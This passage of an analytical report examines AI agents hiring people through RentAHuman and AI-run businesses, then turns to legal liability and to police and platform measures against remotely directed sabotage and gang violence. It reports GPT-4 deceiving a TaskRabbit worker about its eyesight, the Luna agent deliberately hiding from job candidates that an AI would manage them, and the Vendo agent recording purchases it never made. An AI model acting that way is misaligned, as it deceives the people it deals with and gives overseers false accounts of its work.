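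Someone also has to put the parts together. In Krook's example, different people would have the purchases, and nobody would yet have built a weapon. Whoever assembles one is likely to notice what it is. For Spiderweb, the Tymofeyevs assembled the drones and launch cabins in Russia in about a week, following detailed instructions from Ukraine, and they knew what they were making. For the bridge attack, the SBU avoided this problem by hiding the bomb in the cargo before it left Odesa, so the people in Russia only had to move it.

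A principal without territory, a workshop or a trusted couple could still use unwitting people for jobs that need no assembly, such as collecting a parcel, or for crude attacks with things anyone can buy. For anything like the bridge bomb or the drones, he would need at least one capable person who knew what they were building and was willing to build it.

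## What have AI agents got people to do so far?

In 2023, during safety tests before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It did so by claiming to have poor eyesight. By 2026, AI agents could hire people through a website built for the purpose and were managing staff at a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

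The criminal cases show what people will do for someone they never meet, but not whether an AI agent can fill that role. So far, agents have found people easily but have been much worse at keeping track of the work. Most of the tasks they have arranged have been small and harmless, and humans have helped the agents more than the headlines suggest.

### How software hires people on RentAHuman

Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The site looks like a simpler version of freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, but software can use it without a person clicking through the pages.

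RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes how a job works. The customer specifies the task, place, budget and proof they want. People apply, and the customer or the customer's AI agent picks one. The site holds the payment in escrow until the customer reviews the proof and approves the work.

An agent can connect to the site through an API, which lets any program search profiles by skill, location and price, book someone and follow the job. It can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools, which provides the same commands in a form the agent can use directly. Someone still has to supply the money, and Krook notes that an agent hiring people on Fiverr or Upwork would need card details or a login from its user.

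The site therefore helps with four of the six steps a remote principal must complete: finding a person, agreeing on the task, checking the work and paying. It doesn't supply equipment, but most of the jobs need hardly any. One job, which Krook quotes from an agent's February 2026 posting, was to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 7:30 p.m. with a cold Pepsi, which the worker could buy on the way.

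### What 303 postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) is the first systematic study of the site. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings, and two people independently classified each one.

Ninety-nine of the postings, about a third, came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels (52 through the API and 47 through MCP). The other 204 came through the ordinary website.

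A programmatic channel does not prove that an AI acted on its own. A person can write a short script that posts jobs, or approve each of an agent's actions in advance. Mehta and Deshkumar found further signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and other accounts reused nearly identical wording. These signs make it unlikely that somebody typed each posting by hand, but a script would leave the same traces as an autonomous agent.

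Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 a lower bound because software can also operate the website through a browser. That is reasonable for automated postings, but the number that an AI decided to make could be far lower. Workers could not tell either, since the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 from the programmatic channels.

Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million. That median covers all the postings, including the harmless ones, though Mehta and Deshkumar present it as the typical price of abuse. They sort the abusive postings into six kinds, with very different prices.

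| Kind of abuse | Postings | Median offer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending another person's job interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Taking photographs with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
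| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Some of these jobs closely resemble schemes that human criminals already run. One posting offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, much as fraudsters recruit money mules, and 35 people applied. The job of attending someone else's interviews is one that Americans already do for North Korean IT workers. At least some of these postings came through the ordinary website, so the most likely explanation is that human fraudsters had started advertising there.

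The reconnaissance category is much broader than its name suggests. Seven of its 12 postings were for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. The two coders also marked the Pepsi delivery as relevant to security. A more worrying posting was for finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them face to face, and it required skill in researching people from public sources. Mehta and Deshkumar don't know why the poster wanted this. None of the jobs they describe involved arson or violence.

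Abuse was not unusually common on the site either. The table adds up to 35 abusive postings, or about 12 percent of the total, although Mehta and Deshkumar elsewhere count 51, or 17 percent. They cite studies from 2011 and 2012 that found about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, were abusive.

Much of this abuse was crude enough for simple software to catch. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules to detect signs such as requests to open accounts or move the conversation to WhatsApp. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, with one false alarm. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that the test was fair because they finished classifying the postings before they wrote the rules, but this also means they already knew which postings they wanted to catch. The rules would probably do worse on new postings, especially once posters learned to reword their requests.

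### Hundreds of thousands of profiles, few finished jobs

RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage in December 2026. The site has always had far more people looking for work than jobs. In its first days, according to Landes in *Rent-a-Human*, it claimed over 70,000 people and had about 70 AI agents connected, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job to collect something from a post office drew 30 applicants but remained undone.

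The site reported 539,000 workers after two weeks but has added only about 250,000 since. People may sign up out of curiosity or because they want money, so these figures don't measure how many have been hired.

The number of people hired is harder to establish, because Mehta and Deshkumar's figures contradict each other. They write that 295 of the 303 postings, or 97.4 percent, were wholly or partly filled. That can't be right, because 168 postings were still open and customers had cancelled another 50. The 295 is probably the number of workers hired, since Mehta and Deshkumar later divide it between kinds of posting. The postings offered 12,049 places, so 295 hires would fill 2.4 percent of them, but Mehta and Deshkumar elsewhere put the share at 0.8 percent.

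Both figures slightly understate activity on the site, because a few postings were for hundreds of people to follow a social media account, which inflated the number of places. Even so, customers had hired very few people.

Their application totals also differ, with 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. The lower number is more likely to be correct because it matches the sum of the totals for the website, the API and MCP. If there were 295 hires, that is about 100 applications per hire.

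Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed no hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers have applicants do the task as part of applying, then close the posting without paying. To test this, one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application or paid. One test is weak evidence for their view that the practice is widespread, since customers may also have lost interest or paid people outside the site.

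Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, had a similar experience when he spent two days looking for work there. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs himself. He never heard back about the first, which paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He earned nothing from a third job either.

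Software can pester people like this while taking up almost no human time, whereas the phone fraudsters who spoke to a woman in Perm 155 times in nine days had to spend hours doing it. But the messages to Rogers only put him off.

Later figures come mostly from the company and do not show how many jobs people finished. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site, including ones offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. In his profile on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed the company, Liteplo claims monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks of the launch. The homepage gives the number of profiles and countries but not the number of completed tasks, which a marketplace with a good record would have reason to advertise.

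Artificial Studio (2026) goes further and calls the claim that AI agents hire humans there untrue, citing an investigation by Eva Wolfangel for the German newspaper Die Zeit. Wolfangel tried the platform and spoke to people whom bots had supposedly hired. The scepticism is useful, but the conclusion is too sweeping, because agents evidently do post jobs and message applicants. Jobs in which no human helped the agent are much harder to find.

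### A lobster, some beer and a laundromat

In one of the better-documented jobs, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman got a man to release a lobster in Mexico in March 2026. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. For *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, Wilkins corresponded with its anonymous operators, who said it came up with the idea itself, emailed many of about 70 candidates and chose Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta. He rented a dinghy, put the lobster back in the sea and posted photographs.

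The agent then complained in public that it had paid $270 for video and received only photographs. Alvarez posted underwater footage, but the operators noticed that it didn't show the moment of release. They told the agent, which scolded Alvarez again. Checking the work is a problem for any remote principal, and this agent relied on humans to do it because it couldn't see photographs or video. That limit came from how the operators had set it up, since current AI models can interpret images.

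It is unclear whether Alvarez got his money. He complained that he had worked for two days without pay, but the agent's account announced that it had released the $270 from escrow, which is meant to prevent such disputes. The operators said they had sent the payment but that something might have gone wrong on the site.

Wilkins found that many of the other jobs on the site were publicity stunts. The most common was holding up a sign in public. A man in Tokyo, for example, held one saying that an AI had hired him. Other postings clearly came from humans, such as a request for help with laundry in San Francisco. Stunts are weak evidence of what people will do for an AI, because some workers may take the job for the attention.

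Semafor mentions a more practical case, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Semafor doesn't name the model or the convention, and the word "helping" suggests that humans were running much of the event.

RentAHuman's founders also list an "AI-managed laundromat" among their experiments. They say they learn from such projects how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. They don't name the model or report any results, so for now the listing is evidence only of an attempt.

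### A shop and a café with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, has published much more about its experiments, including what goes wrong. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office in about mid-2025. A year later, co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Another AI-run vending machine from the startup went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

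In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells things like books, candles and games. The manager is an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, designed the branding and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers.

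Luna did not tell everyone it interviewed that they would be working for AI. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes this as an oversight. But according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises the company's own account, Luna chose not to disclose this when it judged that doing so would make hiring harder. The company's account deserves more weight because the company could read what Luna had written. If the company is right, an agent with a legal goal withheld the truth from workers because doing so helped it complete its task, much as GPT-4 did with the CAPTCHA.

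The agent was less reliable after it had hired people. It failed to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day and had to contact its new employees to fix this. It also placed large orders that the shop did not need.

In the summer, one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but lost track of it and acted only after a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Headlines in August nevertheless announced that an AI had fired a human for the first time.

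Humans also did a lot of other work for the shop. Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. The company is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. In the terms used for criminal schemes, this is a staffed operation, because an organisation with money and a legal identity backs the agent. The shop can show how well an AI manages people, but not whether an agent could open a shop without such backing.

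The business has not gone well. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an article by the local news site SFGate, under a headline that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. One visit is weaker evidence than a set of accounts, but it gives little reason to think that Luna's forecast came true.

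The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for baristas, screened applications, held phone interviews and made offers. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The budget was originally over $21,000, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. Any new café spends heavily in its first weeks, so the losses alone do not show that Mona was a bad manager.

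Its ordering is better evidence of that. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. Some days it ordered far too much bread, and other days none, so there were no sandwiches. It also often messaged the baristas about work when they were off duty. Petersson said the café had nonetheless passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

The baristas prevented at least one mistake. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

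The workers could correct Mona because they knew what the café was trying to do. The drivers who unknowingly carried drones across Russia could not have corrected their handlers like this. An agent that hid a job's purpose from its workers would lose this help, and an agent that makes mistakes like Mona's, such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove, seems to need it more than a competent human handler would.

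Another of the company's agents, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference held by the business magazine Fortune. About 25 of the magazine's journalists tested it beforehand. They tried to get it to buy firearms and marijuana, and one sent it a fake letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official. Vendo refused each time. But it had trouble handling dozens of orders at once, and it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived only just in time.

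The false records are a more serious fault than the late orders. Proxies may exaggerate what they have done, as they might to a human principal, but an agent can also be wrong about what it has done itself. In a scheme with several proxies, one false entry could send a courier to collect something that nobody had delivered. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things at once.

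These problems also occur outside shops. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research on AI agents up to the end of August 2026. It found better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that they reliably finished tasks or recovered from mistakes. Hiring people fits this pattern well, because an agent can now book a worker with a single command, but someone still has to notice if the worker doesn't turn up.

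This evidence comes from only two businesses and a handful of errands, and a company that studies failures has a reason to publicise the funny ones. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes. The finding least likely to change is that people will work for an AI if the job is legal and somebody pays them. The baristas and shop workers did so for months and apparently needed little persuasion.

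### Could an AI-directed crime leave nobody responsible?

Krook worries that an AI-directed crime might leave nobody to convict. Even the agent's developer may escape blame, because it did not foresee the crime. Such a case would be an example of a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms caused by machines that their makers can neither predict nor fully control.

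Krook sets out three scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. In the second, the user is anonymous, so nobody can tell what they intended. In the third, a user orders a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people who each see only a small part of it.

Only the first scenario needs a new legal answer. In the second, police would have to find the user, and they have so far failed to find Agent 47, who directed Johannes Natland to his guns. In the third, the user wanted the crime and set it in motion, and English law already treats someone who procures a crime as if they had committed it, but it would be hard to prove who gave the order. Putting an AI agent between the user and the workers would make it harder both to find the user and to prove who gave the order, because the workers could not describe a person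 they had never dealt with.

The first scenario may also be rare now. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for agents that had used RentAHuman in ways their users did not expect and found only suggestive examples. In one, a coding assistant seems to have posted seven software and design jobs from within a programmer's editor, possibly without the programmer noticing. Even in that case, they could not rule out that a human was responsible for the posts.

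Krook uses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail to show how the law treats encouragement by a machine. In December 2021 Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told his Replika chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot told him that this was wise and that he could do it. Police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook argues that a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts require very little encouragement. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal said that replying "oh goody" to a man who said he would kill his wife could be enough.

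Chail was still responsible for what he did. A crime would be left without a culprit only if the person who carried it out was innocent too, as a delivery driver with a sealed box might be.

To close the gap, Krook proposes several new offences. Users and workers would face strict liability, but only for risks that are common knowledge. Under strict liability, a court could convict them without proof that they intended harm. Anyone who knowingly got round an agent's safety restrictions would commit a separate offence. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public and for risks to society as a whole. Krook rejects prosecution of the AI itself as impractical.

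The case for strict liability is much stronger for users than for workers. A user chooses to give an agent money and can limit what it spends, so the threat of punishment gives them a reason to be careful. Strict liability would be harsh, though, on a user whose agent a third party had hijacked with hidden instructions, which Krook acknowledges could happen. A worker who knows nothing about the crime, as was probably true of some people in the Crimean Bridge case, has little chance to prevent it. Krook would limit liability to risks that are common knowledge, which would spare some workers, but it is hard to say which risks those are for a task as ordinary as phoning a library.

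The same difficulty arises in employment law. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), by a lawyer who signed up to the site, argues that existing law does not fit a hiring party that is not a person. Andon Labs avoided the problem by employing Luna's workers itself, so the workers know whom to sue if they aren't paid. Lawmakers could require something similar of everyone who connects an agent to a hiring site by treating whoever supplies the money as the employer. Mehta and Deshkumar more modestly propose that sites tell workers truthfully whether a job came from a person or a program.

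Rules like these would work best on companies and users who can be identified. Someone who wanted an agent to hire people for a crime would try to use an anonymous account, and a label on the job posting would not reveal who paid for it.

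## What has stopped these schemes?

Hardly anyone has tried the rules proposed for AI agents yet, but police, banks and technology companies have spent years trying to stop human principals. Most of their measures aim at a *chokepoint*, a step that a scheme cannot easily avoid and that others can block. Blocking it does not always reduce the harm, because the scheme may move to another method, place or platform. This *displacement* is often harder to see than the arrests or seizures that caused it.

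### Recruits who refuse, talk or work for the police

A recruit who turns down a job stops it before any harm occurs, while the principal is still finding someone or agreeing on the task. If he also reports the offer, police may catch a recruiter who came in person, as at Tesla, but probably not one who uses only Signal, as in the approach to the BBC's Joe Tidy. A refusal hinders a fully remote principal very little unless suitable people are scarce.

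Recruits who accept a job can still put it at risk. Johannes Natland talked to a friend about his before he left Norway, and one of the men in the plot against the Etihad flight lost his nerve at check-in. Proof of the work can also become evidence against the people who did it. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse streamed the fire to Dylan Earl, and Earl's messages later helped the judge work out what had happened, though too late to prevent the fire.

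Undercover officers and informants are a bigger problem for a principal, because he can't easily tell them from real recruits. In most of the American plots that involved an Islamic State planner, officers or informants reached the recruits before anyone was hurt, but the planners were in Syria. The planner of the Etihad plot avoided this risk by relying on a colleague's brothers in Sydney. Few principals have a trusted colleague with relatives in the right city, so good infiltration removes the main advantage of hiring strangers, which is that there are so many of them.

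An officer who poses as a hired killer catches the customer rather than the person hired. The fraudulent murder websites also led to customers being caught, though unintentionally. These customers are unusually easy to find because they have to name the victim, and the victim can often tell the police who might want them dead. A Russian handler who orders a warehouse fire doesn't reveal anything as useful to the police.

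Some participants in RUSI's workshop wanted governments to warn likely recruits that handlers treat them as expendable and will not protect them. RUSI also suggests rewarding people who report an offer. Both proposals are cheap and make sense for recruits motivated by money, but nobody has shown how many people they would deter.

### Intercepting messages and closing accounts

EncroChat sold phones with encrypted messaging, and a large share of its customers were criminals. In spring 2020 French and Dutch police got into the system and read messages for about two months, until the company noticed and warned its users. By June 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 arrests, including those of 197 people it considered high-value targets, and almost €900 million in seized or frozen assets. Police could also read plans as people made them, and Britain's National Crime Agency said it had dealt with more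 than 200 threats to life.

Few other measures have reached so many organisers. EncroChat's users talked to partners and suppliers they trusted, while a recruit's phone usually contains only orders from a username. But an interception works only until the users find out. Europol said that many EncroChat users moved to a rival service, Sky ECC, which Belgian, Dutch and French police also broke into. After Sky ECC shut down in March 2021, the number of active users of a third service, Anom, rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000, according to the FBI, which was secretly running it.

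Phones like these are of little use for hiring strangers, because a teenager looking for money does not own one. A principal who wants strangers has to advertise on apps they already use, which gives the companies behind those apps a chance to stop him at the first step. In a speech published as Polisen's *Folk och försvar, den 11-13 januari 2026* (2026), Sweden's national police chief complained that platforms usually close recruiting accounts only when the police press them, if at all, and often too late. The chief wanted companies to find such accounts in real time and welcomed a government bill that would let police force platforms to take down recruitment adverts. Swedish officers who intervene online themselves currently risk breaking the law on computer intrusion.

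Europol's GRIMM taskforce has also made cooperation with technology companies a priority, according to Cornelia Riehle's *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (2025). There is little evidence yet of what such cooperation achieves. Simple screening rules can catch crude postings, as on RentAHuman, but recruiters can reword an advert or open a new account within minutes. Rebuilding an audience takes much longer. Privet Bot relied on the Grey Zone channel for publicity, so removing that channel would probably have hurt the recruiter more than removing the Privet Bot account.

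Telegram matters most here. It played a role in Russian sabotage, and planners used it in at least 44 percent of the 57 Islamic State plots that Dass counted. For years it gave police very little. In September 2024, a month after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, Telegram said it would hand over the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests. By its own count, it met 14 American requests in the first nine months of that year and 900, affecting 2,253 users, in the year as a whole.

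This was a large change, but those figures count disclosures, not prevented crimes. A phone number can lead police to a recruit or broker in Europe, usually after an attack. It helps much less if it belongs to a handler in Russia, or if the handler registered with a rented number, as the supposed recipient of the Crimean Bridge cargo did.

RUSI still considers Telegram weakly regulated. Telegram reports 41 million monthly users in the EU, just below the 45 million threshold for the EU's strictest platform rules. Experts put the real number closer to 75 million. If they are right, an audit of Telegram's user numbers would oblige it to assess and reduce the risks on its service without any new law.

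### Following small payments

Banks are more effective against fraud than against other schemes because the sums are large and victims complain. In the cases that the FBI's recovery team took on in 2025, banks froze more than half of the money. Fraudsters hire proxies to move the money, so a freeze takes effect during the crime or just after it. Fraudsters respond by finding new accounts or by having victims send cryptocurrency directly.

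Sabotage produces no such complaint, and the payments are small. RUSI describes a case attributed to the GRU in which three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency from a single broker's wallet. Analysts traced the money one step further, to what was probably a cash-to-cryptocurrency exchange in Ukraine.

A payment of $1,000 looks like rent, the price of a used laptop or money sent home. If a bank or exchange flagged every transfer of that size, almost all of the alarms would be false. The broker's wallet is a much better clue. Once police have arrested one saboteur and know who paid him, they can look for other people paid from the same wallet and may be able to stop those who haven't acted yet.

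RUSI presents this as a possibility and doesn't describe any attack that was prevented this way. Blockchain analysis companies can see the payments but don't know who the suspects are, while police know the suspects but may not see the payments. Some investigators also think financial analysis slows a case down.

Tracing payments leads at best to a broker or an exchange, which may be several intermediaries away from whoever ordered the work. Analysts could not establish who sent Bitcoin to Laken Pavan, the Canadian teenager who did reconnaissance in Poland, although the FSB is believed to have recruited him.

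Identity checks on people exchanging cryptocurrency for cash usually come after the harm, when the proxy collects his pay. But ICCT found that handlers often begin with a small payment for a simple task, so a check at the first payment could identify a recruit before he moves on to arson. RUSI's participants thought that enforcing the existing rules would seriously hamper saboteurs and their handlers. Enforcement is difficult because there are so many informal exchange desks. Poland reportedly has more than 200, and one participant said that investigators had found 15 operators on a single street in Toronto. Someone has to visit each desk to record which wallets it uses, and the operator can then change them. RUSI therefore suggests requiring desks to keep wallet identifiers that investigators can check.

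Even perfect checks on cryptocurrency would not stop all payments, because Russian networks have also used cash couriers, intermediaries' bank accounts and, in Vilnius, a used car. If a handler cheats his recruit by not paying, there is no payment to trace.

### Explosives, grenades and parcels

Controls on supplies act at the third step, equipping the proxy, and the best evidence for them comes from Sweden. In 2023 the national bomb data centre began a campaign to stop commercial explosives from leaking out of the construction and mining trade, with more inspections, better workplace records and closer contact with companies. According to the centre's *Lägesrapport avseende explosiva och andra farliga ämnen* (2026), these explosives accounted for only about 9 percent of criminal bombings in 2025. The centre attributes this low share to the campaign, along with better investigations and tougher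 sentences.

A law that came into force in July 2025 closed some of the remaining gaps. In 2023, for example, one municipality withdrew a company's permit to handle explosives, but the company kept working under its permits from others. The law came too late to explain much of the decline.

Explosions nevertheless reached a record 186 in 2025. Gangs had moved to fireworks, which were involved in 51 percent of the explosions, and smuggled hand grenades, which caused 37 percent. The centre attributes the change to the shortage of commercial explosives. This is the clearest case of displacement in the record, because the measure reduced the supply of commercial explosives but the total number of explosions still rose.

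The substitutes may be less effective. Of the grenades that attackers threw in 2025, 65 percent exploded and 28 percent did not work. Grenades killed nobody that year, though they injured people inside buildings. Devices made from fireworks badly injured some of the children hired to use them. So restricting supplies may have made the average attack less deadly without making attacks rarer. Unexploded grenades outside blocks of flats are still dangerous, and the centre reports that children have picked some up.

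Police also seized 143 grenades from hiding places in 2025, more than the 120 that attackers used. The seizures prevented fewer than the 143 potential attacks the centre claims, because attackers used about 1.2 grenades per attack, and gangs might not have used every grenade they had hidden and could replace some of those they lost. Almost two-thirds of the seized grenades came from five large caches in southern Sweden. Still, somebody had to smuggle each grenade into the country, so a gang that loses 50 at once cannot replace them quickly.

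Parcel and baggage checks act later, once a device is on its way. They would probably have caught the Etihad bomb, and cargo operators tightened their checks after the DHL fires. RUSI reports that German authorities later stopped another parcel bomb plot, involving three Ukrainians, before anyone carried it out. Nothing in RUSI's account suggests that screening exposed it. The next known attempt on a cargo plane at Leipzig, in August 2026, used a drone. The attackers may have chosen a drone because parcel checks had tightened, but a single incident can't show that.

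None of this stops a petrol fire, which is one reason why arson is the fully remote principal's most dependable method.

### Arresting or killing the organisers

Removing an organiser can prevent many future attacks, because he finds, instructs and pays the people who carry them out. But he is the hardest person to reach, as the small number of instigators among GRIMM's arrests suggests. Brokers are more exposed because they often work near the target or have to travel. Poland arrested Oleksandr Didenko, whose website supplied North Korean IT workers with identities and laptop farms. His arrest removed a service that several operations had shared.

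The most drastic version of this measure was killing the Islamic State's virtual planners. Dass reports that most of the key planners who were killed died between 2015 and 2017, and that the number of virtually planned plots fell sharply after 2016. He also offers the group's loss of territory as an explanation for the fall. A group in retreat appeals less to sympathisers abroad, and planners under constant attack have less time to coach them.

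Timing alone cannot show whether the killings or the loss of territory caused the decline in plots, because the same military campaign killed the planners and took the group's two most important cities, Mosul and Raqqa. Dass dates the loss of most of the territory to around 2018, after the decline had begun, which seems to favour the killings as the cause. But the territory was already shrinking in 2016, and both cities fell in 2017.

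The deaths of individual planners are slightly better evidence. Junaid Hussain, a British planner, died in August 2015, but virtual planning remained common the following year because Rachid Kassim and others were at work. The Etihad plot reached the airport in July 2017, after several more planners had died. Killing one planner evidently did not stop the method while the group could replace him. Killing many within two years probably contributed to the decline, since a replacement needs the right language and contacts among sympathisers, but the loss of territory must also have made replacements harder to find and protect.

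The method also spread. Dass describes a shift from well-known planners inside the organisation to a loose network of sympathisers who encourage attacks without really planning them. The group's Afghan branch took up remote direction itself. The number of plots fell, but the Crocus City Hall attack came seven years after most of the planners had died.

Closing an organisation's platform leaves its people free to regroup, as the Russian drug shops did after police shut Hydra.

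### Why did shootings fall in Sweden?

Sweden has used most of these measures at once against gangs whose leaders often give orders from abroad. The Swedish police (Polisen) recorded 391 shootings in 2022 (*Skjutningar 1 januari 2022 till 31 december 2022*) and 158 in 2025 (*Skjutningar 1 januari 2025 till 31 december 2025*), a fall of 60 percent. The table shows the police figures alongside the bomb data centre's count of explosions.

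| Year | Shootings | People shot dead | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 391 | 62 | 85 |
| 2023 | 368 | 54 | 138 |
| 2024 | 296 | 44 | 133 |
| 2025 | 158 | 44 | 186 |

Ten of the deaths in 2025 were from an attack on a school in Örebro that was unrelated to gangs. Without them the number would be 34. Shootings have continued to fall, from 114 in the first eight months of 2025 to 53 in the same months of 2026, according to Polisen's *Skjutningar 1 september 2025 till 31 augusti 2026*. Recent figures may still rise a little. Polisen's *Skjutningar 1 januari 2024 till 31 december 2024* gives a total of 296 shootings for 2024, a fall of a fifth since 2023. Skaraborgs Nyheter, a local newspaper, reported 270, which would be a fall of more than a quarter.

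Killers do not seem to have simply switched to other weapons. Homicides of all kinds killed 84 people in Sweden in 2025, down from 124 in 2020 and the fewest since 2012 (Ahlander and Pollard, 2026, *Homicides in Sweden hit lowest level in over a decade in 2025*). By September 2026, Sweden's homicide rate was level with Denmark's (Nielsen, 2026, *Nu har Sverige och Danmark samme drabsrate*).

Police and politicians credit the fall in Swedish shootings to wider powers to eavesdrop, anonymity for some witnesses, longer sentences, and zones where officers can search people without suspecting them of a crime. Swedish courts handed down almost 200,000 months of prison in 2023, twice as many as in 2014, according to *Police in Sweden make headway against gang shootings* (Ahlander, 2024). Sven Granath, a criminologist with the Stockholm police, points to arrests of violent offenders and seizures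 of weapons in *Shootings Are Down in Sweden* (The European Conservative, 2025).

Most of these people work for the police or the government and have a stake in the explanation being accepted. Sweden also introduced so many measures at about the same time that nobody can say how much each contributed. 2022 was the worst year on record, so some decline was likely anyway. Manne Gerell, a criminologist at Malmö University, told Ahlander that 2024 was calm only by the standards of the previous decade and would have been the worst year on record before that decade.

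Some of the recent calm might also come from gangs settling into a new order. Brå, Sweden's crime prevention council, studied shootings since the mid-2000s and found that they increase when the criminal world reorganises (press release, *Skjutningar ökar vid förändringar i den kriminella miljön*). On this view, arresting leaders can make violence worse for a while as others fight to replace them.

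But the gangs are still looking for attackers, which suggests that shootings haven't fallen simply because things calmed down. The head of the police's national operations department said in early 2025 that demand for violence remained high and that the fall came from a better ability to prevent attacks. The European Conservative reports that police suspected 158 children under 15 of involvement in murder plots in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 36 in all of 2023. The police chief gave a figure of 127 in Polisen's speech, perhaps because of a different cut-off date. More investigations could partly explain the rise in child suspects, but recruitment is unlikely to have collapsed while their number quadrupled. Better prevention therefore looks like the main reason for the fall in shootings, although the evidence is too weak to show which kind of prevention was responsible.

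### Have bombings replaced shootings?

Between 2022 and 2025, the annual number of shootings fell by 233 and the annual number of explosions rose by 101. Even if every additional explosion had replaced a shooting, this would explain less than half of the decline. The timing also fits this explanation only in part. Explosions jumped in 2023, when shootings had barely started to fall, then stayed level in 2024 while shootings fell by a fifth. The two moved sharply in opposite directions only in 2025.

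The police chief links the change to the age of the recruits. Young children often cannot handle a gun, but they can carry, place or throw a grenade. If longer sentences and arrests have left gangs with fewer experienced gunmen, they would have good reason to hire children too young to prosecute and give them grenades instead. Granath emphasises extortion and unpaid debts, for which a blast at someone's front door is often enough. Homes were the target of 129 of the 186 explosions in 2025. Both explanations could be true, since one is about who carries out the attack and the other is about why somebody orders it.

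Sweden's government wants courts to try children from the age of 13, instead of 15, for crimes such as murder and bombing, according to The European Conservative. That would remove one advantage of hiring a 14-year-old, but police already see gangs using children of 12 and younger, so there is a real risk that gangs would switch to children under 13. About 70 percent of the young attackers police catch were already known to them or to social services. The police chief wants social services to respond the same evening a child is found with a grenade, instead of on the next working day. They could then act before anyone is hurt, without having to find the organiser.

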